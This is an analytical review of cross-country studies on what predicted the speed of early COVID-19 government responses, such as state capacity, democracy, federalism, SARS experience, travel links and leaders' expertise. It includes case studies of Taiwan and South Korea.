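Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied up to 31 European countries, the EU members plus Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. They recorded when each government announced a national school closure and a national lockdown. Their main outcome is the number of confirmed cases a country had at the announcement, on a logarithmic scale, so a government that acted at 100 cases counts as faster than one that acted at 1,000, regardless of the dates. Because there were so few countries, they tested each characteristic in a separate linear regression, controlling only for population.

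The study measured state capacity, meaning a government's administrative ability to design and carry out policy, with the World Bank's "government effectiveness" score. The score combines expert assessments and surveys about public services, the civil service and policymaking. Countries scoring one standard deviation higher had almost three times as many cases when they closed schools. If cases double every 2.5 days, they triple in about four days, so this is a fairly small difference in time.

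The ratio fell further, to about 2.1, when Toshkov and colleagues controlled for income per head, hospital beds and the date of the first case, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 4. Governments that scored higher for involving outside experts in policy, and those rated better prepared for an epidemic, also acted at higher case counts.

The number of confirmed cases when a country closed its schools depends on testing as well as delay. If effective governments also ran better laboratories and found twice as large a share of their infections, they would have twice as many confirmed cases at closure as other governments, even if they all closed schools at the same stage of the outbreak. Toshkov and colleagues also ran Cox models of the days from first case to each measure, which mostly found effects in the same direction, but better testing can also detect the first case earlier.

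The pattern also appears far beyond Europe, and when delay is measured from a fixed date rather than from each country's first case. A Cox model of school closures in up to 170 countries, about 96% of the world's states, measured the time from 28 January 2020 to the first ordered or advised closure, including regional ones. It compared only countries that had confirmed their first case on the same day, and controlled for current cases, world region and the virus's spread in that region. Each extra point of government effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 10, lowered the hazard of closing schools by 32%. The model implied that a country with a score like Italy's would close schools about eight days later than one with a score like Egypt's.

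Measures of health systems give similar results. Siedschlag and Yan used a score from 0 to 100 for the staff and facilities in a country's clinics and hospitals. Their estimates imply that countries with higher scores were slower to start domestic restrictions after their first case, with a hazard ratio of about 0.53 for an increase of one standard deviation. Countries with a larger share of people aged 60 and over were faster, with a ratio of about 1.6 for one standard deviation.

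A weak health system might also find its first case late, which would make its government's response look faster than it was. Siedschlag and Yan tested this by adding a score for each country's ability to detect outbreaks, and the result for staff and facilities held.

However, neither hospital capacity nor age clearly predicted how soon a government reached its strictest level. Perhaps weak hospitals made governments quicker to take a first step but mattered less by late March, when every government had seen what had happened in northern Italy. The two models also cover different countries, since the one for first restrictions leaves out governments that acted before their first case.

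Among governments that acted within 30 days of their first case, those rated better prepared took longer to act. Summan and Nandi analysed lockdowns, school closures and travel bans together, and measured each delay as a share of the 30-day limit. The odds ratio for that share was 1.024 per point of preparedness on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.002 to 1.046), which implies that a government expected to take 15 days would take about 18.5 if it scored 20 points higher. The Weibull model by Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues implied a similar gap, of about three days, for school closures.

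### Two results in the other direction

In poorer countries, more effective governments seem to have responded sooner. Nagasivam, Fryatt and colleagues (2022) compared 116 low- and middle-income countries, excluding China, in *Exploring the relationship between national governance indicators and speed of initial government*. They called a response quick if the country reached 25 on Oxford's containment and health index within seven days of its first case or of WHO's pandemic statement of 11 March, whichever came first. By that test, 57 of the 116 governments were quick.

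One extra point of government effectiveness, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, multiplied the odds of a quick response by 13.9 (3.7 to 52.5), which would raise an even chance to 93%. But this estimate depends heavily on the other variables in the model. Without them, the odds ratio was only 1.44 (0.82 to 2.52), which would raise an even chance to 59%, and there might be no effect.

The jump probably comes mostly from adjusting for political stability, which had an odds ratio of 0.99 alone and 0.23 in the full comparison. Effective governments tend to be in stable countries. Once the model holds stability constant, the estimate for effectiveness depends on countries whose governments were more capable than their political situation would suggest, and there can't be many of those among the 116 countries. The direction of the association is more certain than its size, since government effectiveness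 remained a clear predictor when Nagasivam and colleagues tried other thresholds and time limits.

The threshold also measures something different from school closures, because a government could reach 25 by closing its borders, cancelling public events and running an information campaign. The index also counts testing and contact tracing. In the 170-country analysis, more effective governments were slower to close schools and workplaces but faster to introduce testing, tracing and similar health measures. Both results can be true if capable governments began responding early but closed schools and workplaces late.

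In *Governance in Crisis*, Abdel-Motaal and Chun (2025) sorted countries into three groups by quality of governance and found that the best-governed countries closed their schools fastest after their first case. This finding is harder to reconcile with the others. The study used Kaplan–Meier curves, which plot the share of countries that had not yet closed schools each day, without adjusting for other differences between countries. Counting from the first case should, if anything, have made poorer countries look faster, because the virus reached them later.

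One possible explanation is how the analysis treated governments that closed schools before their first case. These governments have negative lags, which a Kaplan–Meier curve can't show. If Abdel-Motaal and Chun dropped them, and many were in poorly governed countries, the poorly governed countries that remained would look slow. A quick check with the public data would be to measure every country's lag from 28 January instead of from its first case.

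Redlin also concludes from data on 173 countries that richer countries responded more quickly, but this finding concerns later changes to their rules rather than their first response. Redlin estimated how strongly a country's Stringency Index followed its case numbers from one to twelve weeks earlier. The link was strongest at a lag of about three weeks, and the lag was shorter in rich countries. Because the baseline regressions include vaccination rates, they use only about 20,000 of more than 100,000 country-days, and nearly all of those 20,000 must come after the first vaccination campaigns began in December 2020. A rich country could have been slow to close its schools in March 2020 and still have adjusted its rules promptly in 2021.

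### Why might capacity slow a government down?

Toshkov and colleagues suggest that capable governments were overconfident about handling an outbreak once it came, while governments that knew their limits acted quickly and forcefully. Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira-Font (2021) make a more formal version of this argument. They studied 36 OECD countries and measured how many confirmed cases per million each had when at least two "hard" measures, such as closing schools and borders, were in place. Countries that spent more on health had more cases by then.

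Bel and colleagues argue that a government that will have to impose hard measures anyway should impose them at once. Suppose 100 people are infected, infections triple in a period with soft measures and halve in one with hard measures, and the government can afford one hard period out of two. If it starts with the hard period, infections go from 100 to 50 to 150. If it starts with the soft one, they go from 100 to 300 to 150. The final number of infections and the economic cost are the same either way. But if hospitals can treat only 200 people, only starting with the soft period overwhelms them. Bel and colleagues therefore argue that a government that waited and then locked down must have misjudged either the risk or its hospitals' capacity.

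The argument is weakest where it assumes that a lockdown would have come anyway. In February 2020 a government could reasonably think that tracing would contain the virus, or that a large outbreak would never come. Waiting kept open the chance of avoiding a lockdown, so it could be a sensible decision even if a lockdown later proved necessary. Bel and colleagues acknowledge that strict measures may not have been the best choice everywhere. They also measured health spending rather than ministers' confidence, and rich countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides confidence.

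Events later in 2020 are better evidence for false confidence. According to Toshkov and colleagues, some of the Eastern European governments that had acted fastest in spring became overconfident after their success and were late to impose new restrictions in autumn. Their administrative capacity can hardly have changed much in six months, so overconfidence explains the delay better than capacity does. Lockdown fatigue and the cost of the first lockdown might also explain it, though. Cabinet papers would help most in distinguishing between these explanations, especially forecasts of hospital demand that ministers saw before they decided to wait.

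A related idea is that governments with weak hospitals acted early because they feared being overwhelmed. This could be true even if no one misjudged the risk. When El Salvador's president announced a three-week school closure on 11 March, before the country had a confirmed case, he argued that if Italy and South Korea weren't prepared, his country was even less prepared.

Hospital beds and intensive care units don't consistently predict the timing of responses better than general measures of government, as they should if worry about hospitals drove it. Sebhatu and colleagues found that OECD countries with more hospital beds acted later, which fits this explanation. But in Europe, Toshkov and colleagues found that a country with one standard deviation more beds closed its schools earlier, at about 40% fewer cases. The coefficient for government effectiveness was smaller in their fuller models,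 and they took this as a sign that worry about hospitals explained part of the delay. But those models also added income and the date of the first case, which could account for the change, and the coefficient for beds has the wrong sign for their explanation.

Capable governments also had more alternatives to closures. Testing, tracing and isolating the infected require laboratories and trained staff, and a government that has them can keep schools open longer. Singapore closed its schools 75 days after its first case, and its education minister had said earlier that the country still had other options. The strongest support for this idea comes from the 170-country analysis, which found that capable governments were slower to impose closures but faster to test and trace. If false confidence were the only cause of delay, they would have been slower at both.

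A sharper test would compare equally capable governments that were and weren't tracing contacts in February. If having alternatives to closure explains late closures, the governments that were tracing should have closed later than the others. The dates of tracing policies wouldn't be enough for this test, because a policy can exist on paper without reaching many contacts.

Experts inside government may also have slowed the response. Political scientists distinguish a precautionary response, which disrupts everyone's lives before the danger is clear, from a proportionate one, which starts with the infected and the vulnerable and escalates as evidence arrives. Health officials tend to prefer a proportionate response, while politicians, who will take the blame for deaths, tend to prefer a precautionary one. In Denmark in early 2020, the health authorities favoured gradual steps and clashed with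 politicians who wanted to move faster.

Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later told a parliamentary committee that he had been frightened to urge a change of plan. Scientists had advised that an alternative approach could make the following winter much worse, and he worried that he might be wrong. By his account, deference to expert advice delayed action even after he had doubts.

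If experts' preferences matter, a civil service with influence over policy should slow closures more than one that is merely competent. In the 170-country data, which includes ratings from a worldwide expert survey, the bureaucracy's influence on policy did predict delay better than its professionalism. The European result for governments that consult outside experts is also consistent with this. However, Toshkov and colleagues also found that health ministers with medical training closed schools sooner, so expertise didn't always mean delay. Dated minutes showing who first asked for a closure, and who objected, would be stronger evidence than either set of ratings.

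Trust may also explain why some governments acted later, because a government may need fewer orders where people trust each other and follow advice. Sweden's government used this reasoning to justify keeping schools open. Toshkov and colleagues found that a country one standard deviation higher in trust between people had about 3.4 times as many cases when it closed its schools, a larger difference than for government effectiveness. If the reasoning holds generally, phone records should show people in high-trust countries staying at home before any order. Bel and colleagues found no effect of trust in politicians across the OECD, though this is different from trust between people.

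### Elections and the fear of blame

Democratic leaders can lose office if voters blame them for deaths, which gives them a reason to act early. But they also face courts, legislatures and citizens who object to restrictions, which may slow them down. Either effect could be stronger, so theory alone doesn't show whether democracies respond faster or slower than other governments.

In the 170-country school-closure model, each extra point of democracy on a scale from 0 to 10 raised the hazard of closing schools by about 35%. Going from a score like Turkey's to one like Chile's implied closing schools 8 to 11 days sooner. The gap was 12 to 16 days where the state was weak and 5 to 7 days where it was effective. One possible explanation is that politicians can shift blame to a respected civil service, so they feel less pressure to act at once.

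Electoral competition accounted for the result. Countries with high turnout but little competition were no faster than closed authoritarian ones. This fits the explanation that leaders acted quickly because they feared blame, since high turnout doesn't threaten a leader who can't lose. Egypt, where electoral competition was weak, resisted public calls to close its schools for about a month after its first case, and its education minister cited the likely damage to tourism and the stock exchange.

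However, democracies were not faster to issue stay-at-home orders, which restrict people more than school closures do. The models also hold government effectiveness constant, so they don't show that democracies were faster overall.

Toshkov and colleagues found that freer countries in Europe acted at higher case counts, but freedom had no clear effect once they added trust between people to the model, because the two scores are correlated. Sebhatu and colleagues also found that democracies within the OECD were slightly slower to respond (hazard ratio 0.939). Bel and colleagues found no effect of authoritarianism in almost the same group of countries, and Nagasivam and colleagues found no effect of political voice and accountability in poorer countries.

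Summan and Nandi found that, among governments that acted within 30 days, regime type didn't predict how long they took. But more democratic countries were more likely to have ordered a lockdown by then, with an odds ratio of 1.055 for each point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. They found no such difference for strict lockdowns, meaning those with curfews, fines or soldiers on the streets. This lack of a difference is similar to the global result for stay-at-home orders.

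Redlin reports that democracies were slower to introduce lockdowns, but the evidence concerns how strict measures were, not when they began. Countries with above-average governance had a Stringency Index about 3.5 points lower, after accounting for cases and vaccinations. The governance measure averages six scores, and only one directly concerns citizens' political voice, so the result can't isolate the effect of democracy or show when it occurred. Redlin also cites Frey and colleagues, who found that a doubling of cases raised strictness 17% more in authoritarian countries than in democracies. This needn't contradict the faster school closures in democracies, because a government can start later and then tighten restrictions more.

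Election dates offer a cleaner test of whether fear of blame affected how quickly governments responded. Many countries had fixed theirs well before the pandemic, so whether a leader faced voters in 2020 or 2023 was nearly random. Bel and colleagues found that OECD governments closer to an election acted at lower case counts, but the effect disappeared when they added nine other European countries, so the evidence is only suggestive. A global version of this test, limited to countries with fixed terms, would be worth running.

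The evidence on party ideology gives little support to the idea that governments simply weighed health against business. Toshkov and colleagues expected governments led by parties on the economic right to act later, but found no difference. Governments led by traditionalist and nationalist parties acted somewhat sooner. Bel and colleagues found no effect of left-right ideology.

### Federal bargaining

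Federal countries might respond slowly because the national government has to negotiate with regions that run the schools, hospitals or police. It may also struggle to collect comparable data from them. But a region can act without waiting for the national government, and its neighbours may then follow.

The findings conflict on which effect was stronger. Toshkov and colleagues found that federal states and countries with powerful regions acted at higher case counts, though the pattern was clearer for countries with powerful regions. Bel and colleagues found that federal states acted at lower case counts. In the 170-country data, the strength of regional government made no clear difference to school closures. That analysis included regional closures, so a federal country would count as having acted once its first region did. Redlin cites a finding by Ferraresi and colleagues that very decentralised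 countries were less strict at a given number of cases.

The small number of federal states probably explains much of this. The European sample has only four: Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland. One unusual country can change the sign of their average. The OECD sample adds federations outside Europe, such as Australia, Canada and the United States, which differ from those four in location, size and much else. Toshkov and colleagues also counted only national measures, which makes a federal country look slow if its regions closed their schools one after another.

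Bargaining should delay only the decisions that governments have to share. Where the national government controls the borders and the regions control the schools, border closures should face a normal delay and school closures a longer one. Comparing the two measures within each country would also remove the effect of anything that slowed the whole country, such as a complacent prime minister. None of these studies makes that comparison.

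### Why the signs differ

The studies that measured delay, or the number of cases before acting, can be set side by side:

| Study | Countries | What it measured | Higher capacity, preparedness or health spending | More democratic or free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshkov and colleagues | Up to 31 in Europe | Cases when schools closed or lockdown began | Slower | Slower |
| Bel and colleagues | 36 in the OECD | Cases per million at two hard measures | Slower | No clear effect |
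| School-closure model | Up to 170 worldwide | Days from 28 January to first school closure | Slower | Faster |
| Siedschlag and Yan | Up to 90 worldwide | Days from first case to first domestic restriction | Slower | Not tested |
| Summan and Nandi | Those that acted within 30 or 45 days | Days from first case to lockdown, school closure or travel ban | Slower | No clear effect |
| Nagasivam and colleagues | 116 low- and middle-income | Index of 25 within a week of first case or 11 March | Faster | No clear effect |
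| Abdel-Motaal and Chun | Worldwide, in three groups | Days from first case to school closure | Faster | Not tested |

The findings on democracy conflict partly because the studies sampled different countries. Nearly all the countries in the European study held competitive elections, so it mostly compared democracies with one another, not with dictatorships. If leaders act faster because they fear losing an election, that pressure was present in almost every country in the sample. Most European governments are also effective, and the global model predicts that democracy has the smallest effect where governments are effective.

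Correlated predictors explain more. Democratic countries tend to have more effective governments. If democracy speeds a government up and effectiveness slows it down, a model that includes only democracy will mix the two. In the global model the logarithms of the two hazard ratios are 0.300 for a point of democracy and −0.386 for a point of effectiveness. Leaving effectiveness out would give democracy a coefficient of roughly:

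0.300 − 0.386 × d

Here, d is how many points more effective a country tends to be for each extra point of democracy. The formula is exact for a linear regression and approximate for a Cox model. If d is 0.5, the coefficient falls to 0.107, a hazard ratio of 1.11 instead of 1.35. If d is about 0.78, the coefficient is zero, and if d is higher, democracies appear slower to respond. So a study that controls poorly for state capacity can find no effect of democracy, or a negative one, without contradicting the global model.

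Including every variable in one model doesn't solve the problem. In Siedschlag and Yan's data, the health-system score has a correlation of 0.61 with both the share of older people and the size of the economy. Countries with strong health systems mostly have old populations, yet the model estimates opposite effects for the two. It can separate those effects only from the smaller number of countries that don't fit this pattern.

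The date of the virus's arrival affects measured response times most when they are counted from the first case. The virus often reached rich countries weeks earlier, so they have longer lags even if they acted on the same day as poor ones. Summan and Nandi found an average lag of 9 days in low-income countries and 22 days in high-income countries.

In their models, the effect of wealth also seems to depend on whether the date of the first case is taken into account. The models of delay leave that date out, and richer countries tend to be slower in them. The models of whether a government acted within 30 days include it, and there high-income countries had about five times the odds of low-income countries of ordering a lockdown in time. The two sets of models differ in other ways, so the date may not explain the whole contrast. But each day's delay in the first case raised the odds of a lockdown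 within 30 days by 7%, which compounds to a factor of more than seven over a month. Differences in arrival dates could easily hide an advantage of wealth, or make wealth look like a disadvantage.

Case counts at closure have a similar weakness. If every government in Europe had closed its schools on 13 March, those with older outbreaks would have had more cases and looked slower. In Toshkov and colleagues' fuller models, countries had about 6% to 9% fewer cases at closure for each day later that their first case appeared. Government effectiveness still predicted more cases after adjusting for the date of the first case, which is one reason to take that result seriously.

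The text of Siedschlag and Yan's paper contradicts its tables on trade openness and economic growth. They write that smaller and more open economies were likelier to reach their strictest level of restrictions sooner. The tables support the claim about size, with a doubling of economic output lowering the chance of reaching that level on any given day by about 15%. But the coefficients for trade openness are also negative, at about −0.04 a point, where a higher score means more open. As printed, they mean that a country one standard deviation more open was about a third less likely to reach its strictest level on any given day. Siedschlag and Yan also write that economic growth sped up first restrictions, although its coefficient is negative.

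Either the text is wrong about the sign, or the published score runs in the opposite direction from its description. Bel and colleagues found that OECD countries with more trade and tourism acted at higher case counts, which they attributed to fear of the economic cost. That finding agrees with the coefficients, not the text. The two studies measure openness differently, so this doesn't prove which explanation is correct, but the working paper isn't reliable evidence that open economies moved faster.

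### What survives

The best-supported association is that countries with more capable governments or better-resourced health systems were slower to impose broad closures. It appears in studies of Europe, the OECD and the world, whether delay is measured from a first case or from a fixed date. De Simone and Mourao, cited by Redlin, also found that wealth and the rule of law slowed restrictions on movement within a country. The exceptions are an unadjusted comparison and a study of poorer countries that uses an index that also counts testing and tracing. The differences in timing are mostly between a few days and about a week.

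More capable governments were faster to set up testing and tracing, so they were not slow in general. Whether that was enough to justify keeping schools open longer depends on how well the testing and tracing worked.

The result for democracy is less certain. Countries with competitive elections probably closed their schools sooner when state capacity is held constant, but there is no good evidence that they ordered people to stay at home any sooner or later. Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023), in *COVID-19 and democracy*, reviewed 94 early articles and concluded only that democracy seems to have affected some aspects of governments' responses. Federalism has no consistent association with how quickly governments responded.

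None of these associations is securely causal, because civil services and constitutions aren't randomly assigned, and both are related to wealth, region and history. Eastern European countries, for example, tend to have lower effectiveness scores, less trust between people and separate health ministries, and Toshkov and colleagues found that each of these was associated with faster action. They also suggest that many of these countries' more recent experience of authoritarian rule may have played a part, but they didn't test this. With about 30 countries, it is very hard to tell which of these characteristics mattered, or whether these governments acted early for some other reason they shared, such as a later outbreak or each other's example.

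Toshkov and colleagues also tested more than two dozen characteristics against two outcomes, so two or three tests would probably look significant by chance even if none of the characteristics had any effect. They reasonably describe their results as promising hypotheses. The global model has more countries and better controls, but it still depends on when each country found its cases and on the assumption that countries with the same first-case date differed in no other important way.

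More regressions on the same 180 countries are unlikely to settle this, because the number of countries can't grow and their characteristics will stay correlated. Comparisons within countries have a better chance, for example between border closures and school closures in federations, or between spring and autumn 2020 in governments whose confidence had changed. Records of what ministers knew and feared when they decided to wait also have a better chance.

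## Earlier epidemics, travel links and leaders' expertise

In January 2020, the governments of Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore still had plans and laws dating from SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. They acted early against COVID-19, and many observers have attributed this to their experience with SARS. But SARS also started in China and spread along many of the same travel routes. The places it hit hardest tended to have the most reason to fear another virus from China, so it is hard to tell how much their governments' early action was due to what they had learned and how much to their exposure.

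### Scoring early action in Asia

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Effective COVID-19 Control*, compared seven places in East and South-East Asia from 1 January to 30 May 2020. They scored the strictness of 18 kinds of measure from 0 to 100. Eleven came from OxCGRT, and the other seven included quarantine, mask-wearing and setting up a national task force. To measure timeliness, they multiplied each measure's score by a weight:

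w = (100 − C) / 100

Here, C is the number of confirmed cases on the day before the measure began. The weight is zero once C reaches 100. A measure that scores 75 counts for 75 if C is 0 and for 60 if C is 20. The timeliness score is the average of these weighted scores over all 18 measures.

The table compares these scores with average daily strictness on the same 18 measures and with WHO's count of SARS cases.

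| Place | Timeliness score | Average strictness | SARS cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 62.4 | 66.2 | 1,755 |
| Taiwan | 55.9 | 52.1 | 346 |
| Vietnam | 53.9 | 66.8 | 63 |
| Singapore | 50.1 | 67.4 | 238 |
| Japan | 42.4 | 50.3 | 0 |
| Mainland China | 4.2 | 74.2 | 5,327 |

South Korea, the seventh place, has an average strictness of 62.3 but no published timeliness score.

Chen and colleagues attribute the quick responses of Hong Kong and Taiwan to lessons from SARS and to their closeness to mainland China. The first five places in the table rank in the same order on timeliness as on number of SARS cases, except that Vietnam and Singapore are swapped, giving a rank correlation of 0.9. Chance alone would produce a match at least this close about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orderings). But adding mainland China, which had the most SARS cases and the lowest timeliness score,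 cuts the correlation to 0.09.

It makes sense to leave mainland China out, because it already had hundreds of confirmed cases when the authorities locked down Wuhan, so even very strict measures earned no credit. Still, the experience of SARS didn't prevent a slow start. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* dates the government's joint control mechanism to 44 days after the first patient fell ill. That was faster than in 2003, when China's nationwide response to SARS began about five months after the first case.

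The score also depends on population and testing. Measures stop counting once a country reaches 100 cases, which is about 13 per million people in Hong Kong but only 0.8 per million in Japan, so Japan reached the cutoff when its outbreak was much smaller relative to its population. When Japan's government asked all schools to close on 27 February, the country had already passed 100 cases, so the request added nothing to its score. But Japan also restricted testing to protect its hospitals, which kept the case count down and probably raised the score. Vietnam was at a similar disadvantage because of its large population and still scored higher than Singapore.

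Japan's low score does fit the explanation based on experience. *Factors Influencing Asia-Pacific Countries’ Success Level in Curbing COVID-19* notes that Japan had less experience of comparable epidemics than South Korea, Vietnam, Malaysia or New Zealand. But the score combines timing with strictness. Japan took its first measure before its first case, so its low score partly reflects a preference for milder measures rather than slowness.

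### Memory or proximity?

A larger sample gives some support to the idea that SARS mattered. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared Google searches for "coronavirus" in 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China, from 20 to 31 January 2020. After accounting for confirmed cases, trade with China and continent, search interest was about 19 points higher on a 100-point scale in places where SARS had killed someone. The average was 9. Most places had no cases yet, so their own outbreaks can't explain the difference.

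Ru and colleagues used Cox models for 142 countries and territories to study how soon after its first case each government adopted the strictest level of six measures. A doubling of confirmed cases raised the hazard of closing all schools by about 52% in most countries, but by about 150% where SARS had killed people. The other five measures showed the same pattern, though the size of the difference varied.

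Ru and colleagues conclude that governments with SARS experience responded more quickly. Their published results actually show that these governments reacted more strongly as cases rose, which isn't quite the same. For school closures, the hazard ratio between a government with SARS deaths and one without is:

exp(b + 0.738 × ln(1 + cases))

The results don't include the value of b, the effect of SARS deaths when there are no cases. If b were zero, countries with SARS deaths would respond faster at any number of cases. If it were −3, they would respond more slowly until about 57 cases and faster after that. The model also leaves out measures that governments adopted before their first case, and experience may have mattered most for those.

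Another weakness is that only ten places outside mainland China had SARS deaths. Ru and colleagues report that the pattern holds outside Asia, but by WHO's count only Canada, France and South Africa had SARS deaths there, and France and South Africa had one each. It is hard to believe that a single death 17 years earlier changed how the French government behaved, and France took 53 days from its first case to its lockdown.

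Proximity to China is the main rival explanation. *Assessing the impact of local context and priorities regarding domestic disease outbreaks*, which studied 168 countries from 22 January to 14 April 2020, found that East Asia was the only region with a clearly higher Stringency Index than Central Asia after accounting for cases and development. The study attributes this to the region's early cases and travel links, and warns against concluding that East Asian governments are inherently more active. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found more confirmed cases up to 11 March in countries with SARS experience, but perhaps only because those countries included China.

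Countries that were either hit hard by SARS or close to China, but not both, are more informative. Mongolia borders China but had only nine SARS cases and no deaths. It closed schools and workplaces and restricted public events on 27 January, 42 days before its first COVID-19 case. Canada is far from China but lost 44 people to SARS. Its largest province, Ontario, closed its schools from 14 March, in the same fortnight as most of Europe. These two cases favour proximity as the explanation for very early closures. SARS may still have affected other parts of the response, such as testing or hospital infection control.

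Evidence on whether experience of other diseases helped is also mixed. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* reports quick reactions in African countries that had dealt with HIV, drug-resistant tuberculosis and Ebola. But it counts the United States, which had dealt with SARS and MERS (another coronavirus disease, first identified in 2012), among the poor performers. *Systems analysis of the effects of the 2014-16 Ebola crisis* examined the more useful question of whether governments had changed anything after the epidemic, and found documented changes in ten of the 11 affected countries. A government can use rewritten laws or new laboratories in the next emergency even if its ministers have changed.

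### Travel links and the first case

Governments also differed in how many infected travellers they could expect. The 168-country study estimated this risk from the number of new cases in each foreign country and the number of air passengers arriving from it:

R(j) = sum over all other countries i of C(i) × M(i, j)

Here, C(i) is the number of new cases in country i, and M(i, j) is the average daily number of passengers from i to j. Doubling either number would double country i's contribution to the risk.

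Governments seemed to respond mainly to cases at home. For a country of average development, an increase of one standard deviation in weekly domestic cases would raise a Stringency Index of 50 to about 64. The same increase in imported risk had no clear effect. But only one of the index's nine indicators covers international travel, so the index is a poor way to detect a response to imported cases.

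The most developed countries responded more evenly to the two threats, with coefficients of 0.20 for domestic cases and 0.16 for imported risk at one standard deviation above average development. The article describes poor countries as responding little to domestic cases, but its table implies a much larger coefficient for them, about 0.93. Poor countries had few confirmed cases during those weeks, so even a large coefficient may have changed their scores very little.

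A country with many travel links might also be reluctant to cut them. Bickley, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *How does globalization affect COVID-19 responses?* that more globalised countries restricted international travel later relative to their first case. Their governments may have feared losing trade and tourism, which would fit Bel and colleagues' finding that OECD countries with more trade and tourism acted at higher case counts.

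However, globalised countries also tended to find the virus earlier, which lengthens a lag counted from the first case. In *Reacting, fast and slow*, Forster and Heinzel (2021) measured the time from first case to first compulsory restriction in 163 countries. Among countries whose leaders had no doctorate, the lag was 5.5 to 6.4 days shorter for each week later that the first case came, close to the seven days expected if every government had acted on the same date. At that rate, a country that found its first case four weeks earlier than another would have a lag 22 to 26 days longer.

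Forster and Heinzel included many restrictions besides travel bans, so the numbers for travel bans alone may differ. Even so, the virus's earlier arrival could easily explain much, perhaps all, of the association with globalisation. Comparing countries that found their first case in the same week would remove most of this effect, as would counting every lag from the same calendar date.

Neither comparison would be perfect, because a travel ban can delay the first case. Suppose a government bans flights from China on 1 February and finds its first case on 1 March, giving it a lag of minus 29 days. If the ban had not delayed the first case, it might have come on 10 February, and the lag would have been minus 9 days. The delay therefore makes the government look 20 days faster. Counting from a fixed date solves this problem, though it can make a government with few arrivals look slow.

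### Leaders with doctorates

Forster and Heinzel mainly asked whether leaders who rely on scientific expertise respond sooner. They treated a doctorate as a sign that a leader relies on such expertise, reasoning that academic training teaches people to value evidence. Of the 163 leaders, 26 had a doctorate. Compulsory restrictions included closing schools or workplaces, cancelling events and limiting travel.

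On average, governments led by people with doctorates were no faster. The difference was half a day in the other direction, with a standard error of 2.7 days. The pattern changed when Forster and Heinzel let the difference vary with the date of the first case. In their preferred model, it is:

Difference in days = −45.0 + 4.3 × w

Here, w is the number of weeks between the end of December 2019 and the country's first case, and a negative difference means that leaders with doctorates acted sooner. The model implies that they acted 28 days sooner if the first case came in late January, 11 days sooner if it came at the end of February, and about 2 days sooner if it came in mid-March, when the difference was no longer statistically significant.

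The 45-day figure applies to countries with a first case in week 0. China was the only such country, and its president, Xi Jinping, has a doctorate in law. The figure is an extrapolation because there was no leader without a doctorate to compare him with. Forster and Heinzel found that the overall pattern remained when they left China out.

The estimates for January also depend on the model. The head start for a first case in late January is 17 days without other variables, and rises to 28 when the model includes measures of wealth, democracy, health care, age structure and the leader's own characteristics. Including them also reduces the sample from 163 countries to 130. Only some of the 26 leaders with doctorates faced a first case in January or February, so a few governments could strongly influence the result.

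Vietnam closed public schools six days after its first case. Its leader, Nguyễn Phú Trọng, had a doctorate in politics, which fits the hypothesis well, but the country had also experienced SARS and borders China. Forster and Heinzel control for continent, which doesn't separate Vietnam from Asian countries with different histories. Adding SARS deaths to the model would be a simple and useful check.

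Germany fits this pattern less well. Angela Merkel had a doctorate and a background in science, but Germany took 46 days from its first case to its first control on internal movement, the same as Britain, according to data from Delatorre and colleagues.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a restriction. Forster and Heinzel give a lag of 45 days for the United States and six for Vietnam. But the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China on 2 February, about 12 days after its first case. Forster and Heinzel's list includes international travel restrictions, so their coding must have excluded this one. Counting partial travel bans might shrink the gap between the two countries considerably.

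Forster and Heinzel argue that the difference disappeared in March because governments could now copy each other and no longer had to interpret the science themselves. That is plausible, given how many governments acted in the same fortnight. The timing of first cases could also be part of the reason, since a country that found its first case in mid-March, when nearly every government was imposing restrictions, had little room to act either very early or very late.

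Even if leaders with doctorates did respond sooner, that wouldn't prove scientific advice was the reason. A doctorate in law includes no training in epidemiology, and some of the expert advice in Britain and Denmark favoured waiting. More specific expertise may matter more. Toshkov and colleagues found that countries whose health ministers had medical training closed schools sooner. Records of who advised each leader, what they recommended and whether the leader agreed would be a better test of the explanation than leaders' degrees.

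### Taiwan acts before its first case

Taiwan made its early decisions with very little information. On 31 December 2019 it asked WHO about reports of at least seven cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, and its officials began inspecting passengers on flights from the city that day. In mid-January it sent two experts to Wuhan to learn more. It activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case.

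Other governments knew about the pneumonia within days. Taiwan's advantage was that its officials had somewhere to send the information and people with the authority to act on it. After SARS, Taiwan had created a national health command centre and strengthened its disease control laws, so it already had a structure for coordinating ministries when COVID-19 arrived.

Taiwan then banned exports of surgical masks on 24 January. On 6 February it barred residents of mainland China from entering and began rationing masks through its health insurance system. It delayed the start of the school term until 25 February, and on 19 March it closed its borders to most foreigners. Chen and colleagues also describe how Taiwan combined health insurance records with customs and immigration data, and used phones to monitor people in quarantine.

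The Stringency Index would count Taiwan's travel bans and delayed school term, but not its mask rationing, quarantine monitoring or command centre. Taiwan never ordered a general lockdown that spring, so if response lag is measured up to a lockdown, Taiwan's lag is censored, just as it is for a government that did almost nothing.

Experience with SARS could have saved Taiwan time, because the command centre and its legal powers already existed before COVID-19. But the dates don't prove that SARS caused the early response. Taiwan also had heavy traffic with mainland China and was outside WHO, which gave it reasons to seek information for itself.

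### South Korea prepares to test

South Korea had three SARS cases and no deaths in 2003. Its formative epidemic was MERS, which one traveller brought back from the Middle East in May 2015. The outbreak spread mostly through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Officials at first refused to name the affected hospitals, which angered the public and made it harder for people to know whether they were at risk.

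The government then changed the law so that investigators could use phone location data, payment records and security cameras to trace infections. It also introduced a way to approve new tests quickly during an emergency, which *Learning from the past* links to the rapid testing of 2020. These changes made a faster response possible more directly than memory of MERS alone, which would not have given officials the authority to approve a test.

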